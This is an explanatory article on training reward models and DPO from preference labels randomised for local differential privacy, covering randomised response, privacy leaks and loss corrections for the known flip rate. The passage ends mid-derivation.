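# Training reward models on preference labels randomised by the user, and correcting for the known noise

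## What are preference labels, reward models and randomised response?

Developers train chat assistants partly on comparisons between answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and the developer records the choice as a one-bit preference label, A or B. The developer then fits a reward model to a large number of these labels. The model gives every answer a score, which the developer uses in place of further human choices. Under local differential privacy, each person's device flips the bit at random, with a published probability, and sends the developer only the result.

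Suppose an app shows a user the question "Should the state pay for abortions?" with two draft answers. Answer A argues from the health of the pregnant woman, and answer B from the moral standing of the foetus. The user picks A. Her politics are easy to guess from that choice. With randomisation, her phone might report A with probability 0.73 and B otherwise, so a developer who receives an A cannot be sure that she chose it. Can the developer still train a reward model on such labels? And if the training method accounts for the known flip rate, will the model be as accurate as one trained on the true choices?

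*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, besides political views, preference labels may reveal investment strategies, risk preferences and financial objectives. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) point out in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* that some people may also be unwilling, or legally unable, to give a developer their raw feedback. If these people couldn't randomise their labels, the developer would realistically get none from them.

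### From comparisons to a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained language model on good example answers. The tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, people choose between them, and the developer fits a reward model to the choices. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

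People supply choices, though, and the developer wants scores. The bridge is an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, people choose each one 50% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, people choose A 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4.

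A true label is one that matches what the person chose, and it is noisy even before the phone randomises it. With a reward gap of 1, about 27 people in 100 choose the answer with the lower reward, and their labels are still true. This noise limits reward accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher reward. If every pair in a test set had a gap of exactly 1, a perfect reward model would score about 73%.

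The formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another response's reward for the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best language model.

To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average of

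−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model already scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, this loss is 0.13 and the label barely changes the parameters. If the model scores it 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the label pushes the reward gap about seven times as hard. Surprising labels therefore have the most effect on training, which helps if they record real choices but does harm if a phone generated them at random.

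Most of the theory uses a simpler, linear reward model. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, write the reward as r = φ·θ. The vector φ is a fixed list of numbers describing the prompt and answer, and θ is a list of weights that the developer has to estimate. One way to get φ is to take a pretrained language model and remove its last layer; θ then plays the part of the missing layer's weights. Writing x for the difference φ(A) − φ(B), the Bradley–Terry model becomes

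P(A over B) = σ(x·θ),

which is ordinary logistic regression on the difference in features.

As a toy example, suppose an answer has two features, the first recording whether it mentions seeing a doctor and the second measuring its length. Answer A has features (1, 0.2) and answer B has (0, 0.8), so the difference is x = (1, −0.6). If people's weights are θ = (1.5, 0.5), the reward gap is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, and people prefer A 77% of the time. Real features are far more numerous and lack such clear meanings, but the linear case is still close to practice. As Rafailov and colleagues describe, a full reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one linear layer on top that outputs a single number, though training usually adjusts the layers underneath as well.

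Once the reward model exists, it steers the language model. The developer looks for the language model that maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how strongly moving is penalised. The penalty keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The problem has an exact solution, which multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(r/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With β = 0.5, a reward lead of 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by about 7.4, while a lead of 0.5 multiplies them by about 2.7. The size of the gaps therefore matters as well as their sign, and a reward model that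 ranked every pair correctly but halved every gap would steer the language model more weakly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. It runs the exact solution backwards. If the rewards determine the best language model, then the language model determines the rewards, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt:

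r(answer) = β log(probability now ÷ probability under the starting model) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving the same logistic loss with the language model's probabilities in place of the rewards. The developer trains the language model directly on this loss, without reinforcement learning. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat the standard RLHF method on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much easier to implement and more stable to train. A flipped label enters the DPO loss at the same point as it enters the reward model's loss, so the change matters less for privacy than it appears to.

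### Differential privacy, central and local

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what an algorithm puts out. The definition comes from a 2006 conference paper whose journal version is Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's data. A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

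Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S).

The bound holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0 the two distributions would be identical, and nobody could learn anything about the data from the output. One person's data can change the probability of any output by about 10% at ε = 0.1, and by a factor of 55 at ε = 4. The mathematics does not determine the right value, and Dwork and colleagues leave the choice to policy. A common variant adds a small slack, δ, to the right-hand side.

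An algorithm can meet this definition only if it uses randomness or ignores its data. The definition covers only the effect of taking part in a study, which is less than the word "privacy" suggests. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. Differential privacy doesn't cover this harm, because his premiums would have risen whether or not he took part.

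Anything a developer computes from a differentially private output, without going back to the raw data, is private to the same degree. Once a phone has randomised a label, the developer can train on it repeatedly and publish the resulting model without weakening the privacy guarantee for that label.

Who adds the noise depends on whom people trust. In the central model, everyone gives raw data to a curator, who adds noise during the analysis or before releasing the results. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the privacy guarantee covers the program's output, so it does not protect the raw data if someone breaks into the server. In the local model, each person adds noise before sending anything, so an intruder finds only noisy data. Google's RAPPOR system, which collects browser statistics, and Apple's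 system for estimating which emojis are popular both use the local model.

Local privacy reduces accuracy because each person must add enough noise to protect their own data without relying on anyone else's noise. Dwork and colleagues work out the gap for the simplest task, counting how many people in a group of n have some trait. A trusted curator can add noise of size about 1/ε, however large the group is. With local noise, the error grows like √n/ε, which is roughly 100 times larger for 10,000 people. As a share of the group, the local error still shrinks as n grows, so large collections can work if the signal is strong. According to NIST, Apple's estimates are useful only for the most popular emojis. NIST also named machine learning as an application that typically does not use the local model, so a reward model is a demanding test of it.

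It helps that often only the label in a preference dataset is secret. Label differential privacy applies the definition above to datasets that differ in a single label and treats everything else as public. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021) give examples in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*. An advertising company already knows which adverts it displayed, but not who went on to buy. A streaming service knows what its customers watched, but their ratings are sensitive. Chowdhury and colleagues apply the idea to preferences, arguing that prompts usually come from a collection that is already public. This fits the stock question about abortion, but fits less well when the user typed the prompt herself.

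Treating the inputs as public makes learning much easier. In *What Can We Learn Privately?*, Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) required their algorithms to protect whole examples, inputs included, and showed that for some tasks a local learner then needs exponentially more data than a central one. Ghazi and colleagues protected only the labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, they reported accuracy 20% higher than that of the usual method for protecting both inputs and labels, although the two methods count ε slightly differently.

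Local label differential privacy, the version that matters for the abortion question, puts the whole burden on a randomiser R that runs on the user's device. For any two labels y and y′ and any possible report z,

Pr(R(y) = z) ≤ e^ε × Pr(R(y′) = z).

A developer who trains on such reports also satisfies the central definition automatically, since training only processes them further.

### Randomised response

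The standard randomiser came from survey research, four decades before differential privacy. People dodge embarrassing questions by refusing to answer or by lying, and reassurance from an interviewer never fully prevents this. In 1965, Warner's *Randomized Response* proposed that the interviewer ask for less information. Each respondent gets a spinner that points to "Group A" with probability p and to "Group B" otherwise. They spin it out of the interviewer's sight and say only whether it pointed to the group they belong to. Warner noted that this is mathematically equivalent to having the respondent tell the truth with probability p and state the opposite otherwise, which is what the phone in the abortion example does.

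The interviewer learns little about any one respondent but can still estimate the share of Group A in the population:

estimated share = (share of "yes" answers − (1 − p)) ÷ (2p − 1).

Say p = 0.75 and 40% of respondents answer "yes". The estimate is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, or 30%. Estimates made this way are exactly right on average, provided people follow the instructions.

Randomised response needs a larger sample than direct questioning to reach the same precision. Warner calculated that when the true share is one half and p = 0.75, a survey needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 honest direct answers. At p = 0.5, the answers carry no information.

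People may not answer a direct question honestly, however, and randomised response compares better when Warner allows for this. Suppose there are 1,000 respondents, the true share in Group A is 60%, and one in ten of its members denies belonging to it when asked directly. Randomising with p = 0.7 then cuts the mean squared error to 40% of the direct question's. With p = 0.6, the extra noise outweighs the benefit, and the error is 62% larger than the direct question's. These figures assume that randomising makes everyone cooperate, which Warner treated as a matter for experiment.

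*Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016) proves the privacy guarantee for a version of randomised response with two coins. The respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails; on heads, a second coin decides the answer. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, while someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the same holds for "no" answers, so the procedure is ε-differentially private with e^ε = 3, or ε ≈ 1.1.

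Any other budget works the same way. Let s be the keep probability, the chance that the device leaves the label alone. A given report is then s/(1 − s) times as likely from a person who chose that answer as from a person who chose the other. Setting this ratio equal to e^ε and solving gives

s = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| Privacy budget ε | Largest ratio e^ε | Keep probability s | Labels flipped per 100 |
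|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 38 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 27 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 12 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.98 | 2 |

The values of s come from the same logistic function as the Bradley–Terry probabilities, with s = σ(ε). At ε = 1, the phone passes on the user's choice with the same probability that people choose an answer whose reward is higher by 1.

A theorem of Ghazi and colleagues implies that, when the two labels are equally likely beforehand, no ε-differentially private method reports the true label more often than randomised response does at the same ε. Randomised response also needs to randomise each label only once, so the developer can train on the fixed privatised label for as many passes as needed. Methods that add noise to the training steps, by contrast, use the raw data again at every pass.

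### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Minimising a loss gives a reward model one set of parameters, whereas Bayesian inference gives a probability for every possible set. This is useful when the data are noisy and several reward models fit them about equally well. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probabilities before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed labels under each candidate set. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior, the probabilities after seeing the data. Suppose there are only two candidates for the reward gap between answers A and B, 0 and 2, and the prior gives each a probability of one half. One person chooses A. That choice had probability 0.50 under the first candidate and 0.88 under the second, so the posterior probability of a gap of 2 is 0.88 ÷ (0.50 + 0.88),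 or 64%. If a second person also chooses A, it rises to 76%. For a real reward model the candidates are all possible values of θ, and a computer has to approximate the sum used for rescaling. The same rule applies to privatised labels, but the likelihood must be the probability of the label the developer received, accounting for the chance that it was flipped.

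## What does flipping the label protect if the developer is not trusted?

A developer can also apply Bayes' rule to a single label to learn about the person who sent it. In the abortion example, we can assume that the developer knows the woman's name, the prompt, both answers and the keep probability, has unlimited computing power, and may already have a guess about her politics. As in the setting Wu and colleagues define, the developer receives only the privatised label, and so doesn't know which answer she picked. How sure can the developer become that she picked A?

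### How far one label can move a guess

It is easiest to work in odds, meaning the probability that she picked A divided by the probability that she picked B. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if she picked A) ÷ P(report if she picked B).

The ratio of the two probabilities is e^ε for a report of A and e^(−ε) for a report of B, so one privatised label multiplies or divides the developer's odds by e^ε. If ε = 1 and the developer starts with even odds on her choice, the label moves them to 2.7 to 1, so no analysis of it can make the developer more than 73% sure of what she chose.

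Most developers would start with some idea of which response she picked. The table gives the probability that she picked A after the phone reports A, for three starting guesses.

| Privacy budget ε | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 62% | 87% |
| 1 | 23% | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 45% | 88% | 97% |
| 4 | 86% | 98% | over 99% |

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limit for every method that meets the privacy definition, not only randomised response. The paper deals with an outsider who studies the trained model, and it lets the trainer see the true labels, but the proof also applies to a developer who sees only the privatised labels.

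Randomisation limits only how much the recorded label can change the developer's guess. If the developer was already 80% sure from her earlier messages, randomisation does not reduce that certainty. Whether 73% is low enough also depends on what the developer wants. Someone choosing whom to show a political advert would find a list useful even if it were right for only about three in four people. An employer who wanted to know what she in particular believes would learn much less from her recorded A, because 27 in every 100 people who picked B are also recorded as having picked A. At ε = 4 only 2 in 100 are, so she could hardly claim that her label had been flipped.

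### Training on the same label many times

Training a model on the label and then studying the model tells the developer nothing more about her choice. To see why, let v be anything the developer computes from the report, such as a set of reward-model parameters. Then, with keep probability s,

P(v if she picked A) = s × P(v given report A) + (1 − s) × P(v given report B),

P(v if she picked B) = (1 − s) × P(v given report A) + s × P(v given report B).

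The probabilities of v given each report are the same in both lines, because the developer works from the report, not her choice. Only the weights differ, and no weight is more than e^ε times its counterpart. So v is at most e^ε times as likely under one choice as under the other, and the table also holds for v. Other information about her, such as her browsing history, changes the developer's starting odds but not the e^ε limit on how much v can shift them.

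By the post-processing property, anything computed from the flipped labels keeps the protection that flipping gave them. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) points out that this holds provided no later step reads the raw labels. Jiang and colleagues add a second condition, that the random bits stay secret. If the phone logs which labels it flipped and a crash report sends that log to the developer, the developer can recover the original labels.

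Extra epochs (complete passes through the data) therefore don't weaken the privacy guarantee of randomised response, but they do weaken that of PrivDPO, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose. PrivDPO draws fresh noise whenever training uses an example, so two epochs at ε = 1 each would give a total ε of 2. Jiang and colleagues trained for a single epoch in all their experiments.

The same problem would arise if the phone randomised the label again every time the app synchronised. With nine fresh reports of one choice at ε = 1, the developer could take a majority vote and recover the true choice 93% of the time. The phone should store its first randomised answer and resend that. Google's RAPPOR system stores a randomised value for this reason.

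### How the true label can slip out

The condition about raw labels is easy to break by accident. Fine-tuning before preference training often uses the answers people preferred as examples. If these are chosen using the true labels, the fine-tuning set contains answer A to the woman's prompt and not answer B, so anyone who can read the set knows her choice. Fine-tuning also makes the model more likely to produce A, so an outsider can look for her choice in the model too. Flipping her label in the next stage doesn't undo this, and ε no longer describes the protection she gets. According to Jiang and colleagues, an earlier private-alignment method used part of its training data in this way.

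Their fix is to fine-tune on both answers equally, minimising

−½ [log P(A) + log P(B)].

Swapping the label leaves this loss unchanged, so it reveals nothing about the choice. They argue that nothing essential is lost either, because this stage is meant to get the model used to the subject and format of the data, and the preferences come later. Picking the examples by privatised label instead would also be safe, but at ε = 1 about 27 of every 100 would be answers that people had rejected.

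A developer who never receives the true labels can't fine-tune on them, but a chat app can still reveal them. Suppose the app shows a user two drafts and continues the conversation from the one she taps. Her next message then reaches the server with her chosen answer in the conversation history, so randomising the label hides nothing. The app could avoid this by collecting comparisons outside the conversation. It could also continue from whichever answer the phone reported as preferred, but then a quarter of users would get the answer they didn't want.

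### Who runs the randomiser, and who checks it?

If the developer is not trusted, the user's device has to flip the label, but some methods apply the same mathematics later. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) applies randomised response to World Values Survey answers after the raw responses have been collected and aggregated. This protects respondents from people who see only the randomised labels or the model trained on them, but not from whoever holds the raw responses. PrivDPO doesn't protect users from the trainer either, since the trainer needs the true label to compute the noisy update.

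In Warner's survey, the respondent could watch the spinner, but a phone user can't see whether the app flips her label, and the company she distrusts probably wrote the app. The obvious remedy is for the developer to publish the code in a form that lets outsiders confirm that the app in the shop was built from it.

An auditor who can read what the phone sends could also test the flip rate. If the auditor taps A in 1,000 test comparisons at ε = 1, the phone should send B about 270 times, give or take 30. A much lower count would mean that the app flips too rarely. The test wouldn't catch an app whose random numbers the developer can predict, or one that also records the original tap in its usage statistics, so someone still has to read the code.

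A very cautious user could randomise her label herself by tossing coins before tapping. But the developer wouldn't know her flip rate, and every method of correcting the labels depends on knowing it.

### What the developer still sees

Randomised response hides one bit, which is the user's choice between the two answers. The developer still receives the prompt and both answers, and still knows that she took part, which can itself be revealing. If she rates answers about recipes but always skips the ones about abortion, the developer can see which topic she avoids, because the phone randomises her label only when she gives one.

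The developer can also guess a user's choice from other people's labels. If 90% of users with a history like hers pick A, the developer can guess A for her too. Differential privacy doesn't count this as a breach, because the developer could make the same guess if she had never sent a label.

Jiang and colleagues tried to separate guesses of this kind from real leaks. Their attacker has a trained language model and guesses which of two answers an annotator preferred by comparing the model's scores for them. They measured how much better the attacker did with the trained model than with one that had never seen the preferences, then subtracted the same improvement on pairs outside the training data. The remainder is the advantage from memorised labels. Across three datasets, this advantage was 7 to 10 percentage points with ordinary DPO and below 1 point with randomised response at ε = 0.5.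 This is reassuring about outsiders who obtain the model, but a distrusted developer has the privatised label itself, which at ε = 0.5 raises the chance of guessing the true label from 50% to 62%.

The prompt is often more sensitive than the label. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise the replies. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first, but that sensitive details can still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that reviewers can also see a summary of the user's "memories", which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live.

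Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer, but pointed to a help page after the story came out. OpenAI states in *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services* that authorised staff and outside service providers may look at content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are. Constantin reports that Anthropic also uses human review for users who switch the setting on, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

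Randomising preference labels would have changed very little here, since the contractors were reading the conversations. Giving feedback can even expose more text. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the entire conversation may be used for training. If the woman had typed her own question about abortion, her click would release the question along with her label.

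Filtering the text helps only partly. *Introducing OpenAI Privacy Filter* lists eight kinds of text that the filter masks, including names, addresses, phone numbers, dates and passwords. The sentence "I had an abortion and my parents can't find out" contains none of them. OpenAI also warns that the filter isn't an anonymisation tool and can miss uncommon identifiers. The filter can run on the user's own machine, so an app could mask the names in a prompt and randomise the label before sending either, but the developer could still read what the conversation was about.

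A preference label is a short value from a fixed list, like the browser statistics and emoji choices that Google and Apple collect under local privacy, so a phone can randomise it just as easily. A prompt in the user's own words is much harder to randomise without making it useless. Stock prompts avoid this problem because a question that the developer sends to everyone reveals nothing about any one user.

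### One person, many labels

Suppose she sends ten labels instead of one, comparing ten pairs of answers about abortion and picking the pro-choice answer every time. At ε = 1, her phone will typically report seven of these choices correctly and flip three. Each correct report multiplies the developer's odds that she is pro-choice by e, or about 2.7, and each flipped report divides them by the same amount. Together, the ten reports multiply the odds by e^4, or about 55. A developer who started with even odds would now be 98% sure that she is pro-choice.

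In general, k labels at ε each can have a total privacy loss of up to kε, because the factors by which they change the odds multiply. Ten labels at ε = 1 could in the worst case change the odds by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Each label still has its own guarantee at ε = 1, but her opinion doesn't, because it affects all ten. If the ten comparisons had been about unrelated things, such as bread, tax and football, the developer would have learned a little about her view of each, and combining the labels would have revealed little more.

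Protecting the person requires a stronger definition, user-level label differential privacy, which compares datasets that differ in all of one user's labels. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues study it in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. To get a total budget of ε with randomised response, a phone that sends m labels has to randomise each one at ε/m. With 50 labels and a total budget of 3, each label has a budget of 0.06, so the phone keeps it with probability 0.515, barely better than a coin toss.

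For the linear reward model with d features, n users and m labels each, they prove that the error in the estimated weights is, with high probability, at most about

constant × (e^(ε/m) + 1)/(e^(ε/m) − 1) × √(d/(nm)).

The constant depends on how much the features vary between answers. The last factor reflects the usual benefit of more data and shrinks as users send more labels. The middle factor comes from the noise and is close to 2m/ε for large m. The product of these two factors then grows like √m, so the error bound doubles if every user sends four times as many labels. Past a certain point, asking people more questions therefore weakens the guarantee on the reward model.

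Strictly, this is a ceiling on the error and doesn't prove that randomised response always does so badly. Zhang and colleagues compare it with a floor. In the worst case, no user-level private method can get the error below the order of

d/√(nm) + √d/(√m × n × ε),

and both terms fall as m grows. They conclude that randomised response is far from the best possible. The floor also applies to methods that trust the developer with the true labels, however, so part of the gap may simply be the cost of distrust.

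Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, leaves the labels alone and adds noise during training. At each step it samples users and computes each user's average gradient, the direction in which that person's labels would push the parameters. With many labels per user, these averages tend to lie close together. The algorithm runs a noisy check that most of them are close and halts if they aren't. Otherwise it drops the users whose averages lie far from the rest, averages the remainder and adds random noise before updating the model. One person can shift the result only slightly, so a little noise is enough to hide their contribution. The averages lie closer together as the number of labels per user, m, grows, and the proven error now falls like 1/√m.

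Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on writing positive film reviews and on summarising Reddit posts, with language models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. It beat randomised response and two other user-level methods on both tasks. The summarisation test had 1,800 users with 50 labels each, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with those the model wrote before preference training. At ε = 3, every private method lost more often than it won. At ε = 8, AUP-RLHF with the smaller model won 63% of the time, up from 39%. But at ε = 8 the odds can change by a factor of about 3,000, so the formal guarantee is weak.

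AUP-RLHF computes its gradients from the true labels, so users have to trust the developer. If they don't, each user's phone can limit how many comparisons it reports and divide the whole privacy budget among those. By the formula for randomised response, with a total budget of ε = 3 per user, the error bound is about a quarter as large when each user sends one label as when each sends 50.

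## What goes wrong if the flips are ignored, and how does a corrected loss put it right?

Naive training fits the reward model to the privatised labels as if they were the true ones. This needs no change to the training code, and the resulting model is still useful, but its rewards imply much weaker preferences than the users really have.

Suppose 80% of users prefer answer A to answer B, and their phones randomise at ε = 1. Of every 1,000 users, 585 pick A and send A, and another 54 pick B but send A because the phone flips their label. The developer sees 639 votes for A when there were really 800. In general, if a share p of users choose A, the share of phones that report A is

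p̃ = s·p + (1 − s)(1 − p) = (2s − 1)p + (1 − s).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 produces an 80% preference, while a gap of 0.57 produces a 64% preference. Naive training estimates the gap as 0.57 instead of 1.39, and collecting more labels only makes this wrong estimate more precise. This error is the bias of naive training, and a developer who knows the flip rate can remove it.

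### Strong preferences shrink the most

Rearranging the formula gives

p̃ − ½ = (2s − 1)(p − ½).

Flipping therefore pulls every preference rate towards 50% by the same factor, which is 0.46 at ε = 1. The reward gaps shrink less evenly. If Δ is the true gap between two answers, the naive gap Δ̃ satisfies

e^Δ̃ = (e^Δ + a) ÷ (1 + a·e^Δ), where a = (1 − s)/s = e^(−ε).

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this relation for datasets in which a fixed share of the labels is wrong, whatever the cause. The table gives the gap that naive training produces.

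| True gap | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 1.33 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.88 | 3.31 |

If a reward model ignores the flips, the reward gap it learns between two answers cannot exceed ε. At ε = 1, 27% of phones would report B even if every user preferred A, and the remaining 73% preference for A corresponds to a gap of 1. The model therefore learns nearly the same gap for an answer that 98% of people prefer as for one that everybody prefers.

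Ignoring the flips shrinks large reward gaps by a greater factor than small ones. At ε = 1, a gap of 1 keeps 43% of its size and a gap of 4 keeps only 24%. The developer can't fully correct this later by choosing a smaller β, the penalty on moving away from the starting language model, because a β that restored the weak preferences would leave the strong ones too weak.

Wang and colleagues show the bias in a small synthetic test. They trained a reward model on a single pair of answers, one of which is always truly better, and flipped 20% or 40% of the labels. With the ordinary loss, the predicted preference for the better answer settled near 80% and 60% respectively.

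### When naive training gets the ranking wrong

More than half of the reports favour A exactly when more than half of users prefer A. With enough labels and a model flexible enough to fit each pair's reward gap separately, naive training therefore ranks every pair correctly and gets only the sizes of the gaps wrong. Reward accuracy would be unaffected, because it depends only on the ranking.

Real datasets rarely have many labels for each pair. Suppose nine people compare the two answers from the example above. Most of them will pick the answer that is less popular overall only 2% of the time, but most of their privatised labels will favour it 19% of the time. Correcting for the flip rate wouldn't reverse that wrong majority, because the corrected rate is on the same side of 50% as the reported one.

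The ranking can also go wrong with unlimited data if the model can't represent the distorted preference rates. Suppose a linear reward model has two features, one for mentioning a doctor and one for length, and people value a mention of a doctor at 4 and every extra 100 words at 1. In half of the training pairs the answers differ only in whether they mention a doctor, and in the other half they differ only by 100 words. At ε = 1, naive training estimates these values at 0.96 and 0.43.

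When one answer mentions a doctor and the other doesn't but is 300 words longer, the true gap is 4 − 3 = 1 in favour of the first. The naive gap is 0.96 − 1.30 = −0.34, so the naive model prefers the longer answer. Flipping shrank the one strong preference by a larger proportion than the three weak ones, which together now outweigh it. A more flexible model might avoid this mistake, but only if the training set contained enough pairs that differ in both respects.

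### Correcting the finished model is too late

The relation between true and naive gaps also works in reverse:

Δ = log[(e^Δ̃ − a) ÷ (1 − a·e^Δ̃)].

This formula turns 0.57 back into 1.39, so the developer could in principle train naively and repair the gaps afterwards. But Wang and colleagues point out that the repair needs a pair of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward model scores newly written answers that belong to no pair in the dataset. In a finite dataset, some naive gaps will also exceed ε by chance, and the formula then requires the logarithm of a negative number. The formula also leaves the sign of every gap unchanged, so it can't repair the doctor example. The usual approach is therefore to build the correction into the loss, and there are two main ways to do it.

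### Putting the flip rate into the likelihood

A reward model predicts what people choose, but the developer observes what their phones report. Maximum likelihood can bridge the two if the model's prediction passes through the same random flip as the labels:

P(report A) = s·σ(Δ) + (1 − s)·σ(−Δ).

This is the noise-aware likelihood. The developer minimises its negative logarithm, averaged over the labels received. For the single pair in the first example, the best fit makes the predicted share of reports equal to the observed 64%, which requires σ(Δ) = 0.8 and therefore a gap of 1.39. This is the same as Warner's survey estimate, but the loss also works when many pairs share the same parameters.

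Wang and colleagues arrive at the same method by another route. Their unbiased reward model (URM) loss for a reported preference with gap Δ is

−log[(e^Δ + a) ÷ (e^Δ + 1)].

With a = (1 − s)/s, this loss differs from the noise-aware loss only by a constant, so the two train identical models. The paper's DPO version, UDPO, uses the same formula with DPO's implicit reward gap as Δ. The paper treats a as a setting to tune, because nobody knows how many labels in an ordinary dataset are wrong. Under randomised response, a is e^(−ε).

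It is worth looking at how hard one label pushes on the reward gap during training. With the ordinary loss, a report of A pushes the gap upwards with strength 1 − σ(Δ). With the noise-aware loss, the strength is

σ(Δ + ε) − σ(Δ).

The second term is the current reward model's probability that the user picked A. The first is the same probability after updating on her report by Bayes' rule, where a report of A multiplies the odds by e^ε. The push therefore equals the amount by which the report raises the probability that she picked A. At ε = 1, if the model already scores B 4 higher than A, a report of A raises this probability only from 1.8% to 4.7%. The report is probably a flip, and the push is 0.03, compared with 0.98 in naive training.

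### Why the first guarantee covered only weak privacy

Chowdhury and colleagues studied this estimator for the linear reward model, but they could guarantee its accuracy only when ε > 2LB. L is an upper bound on the length of any answer's feature vector φ, and B is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector θ. Two feature vectors differ by at most 2L, so no reward gap exceeds 2LB. If that limit is 4, the guarantee holds only for ε above 4, where phones flip fewer than 2 labels in 100. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the values of ε that people would choose for privacy.

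The limit comes from the shape of the loss. The proof needs the loss to be convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, so that weights far from the true ones have a clearly higher loss. The ordinary logistic loss has this shape. The curvature of the noise-aware loss for a report of A is

σ′(Δ) − σ′(Δ + ε),

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, which is steepest at zero. This is positive only if Δ is above −ε/2. For a report of B, Δ has to be below ε/2. The proof therefore works only if every possible gap is smaller than ε/2 in size. Since gaps can reach 2LB, a strict reading would require ε > 4LB, but the appendix doesn't track this constant. At ε = 1 the argument covers preferences up to about 62% to 38%, which leaves out the 80% example.

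Although the earlier proof fails, *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* proves that the noise-aware likelihood achieves a near-optimal error rate for every ε above zero. Its proof compares the predictions of two reward models instead of using the curvature of the loss. Flipping multiplies the gap between their predicted rates by exactly 2s − 1, so different rates never become equal. A model that predicts the privatised labels well must therefore also predict the true choices well, although confirming this takes more labels. The paper concludes that a near-optimal rate does not require a special debiased loss.

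That theorem is about the parameters that minimise the loss, but gradient descent may not reach them if the loss surface isn't bowl-shaped. A sensible starting point helps. DPO, for instance, starts with the language model equal to its reference, so every implicit gap begins at zero, where the loss curves upwards.

### A loss that is right on average

Chowdhury and colleagues responded to the problem by designing a different loss. Let ℓ(A) be the ordinary loss if the label is A, and ℓ(B) the ordinary loss if it is B. When the phone reports A, their debiased loss is

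s·ℓ(A) − (1 − s)·ℓ(B),

and when it reports B, the two labels swap places. The developer is rewarding the model for fitting the reported label and for failing to fit the other one, which looks odd until one averages over the phone's coin toss. Suppose the user picked A. The phone reports A with probability s and B with probability 1 − s, so the average loss is

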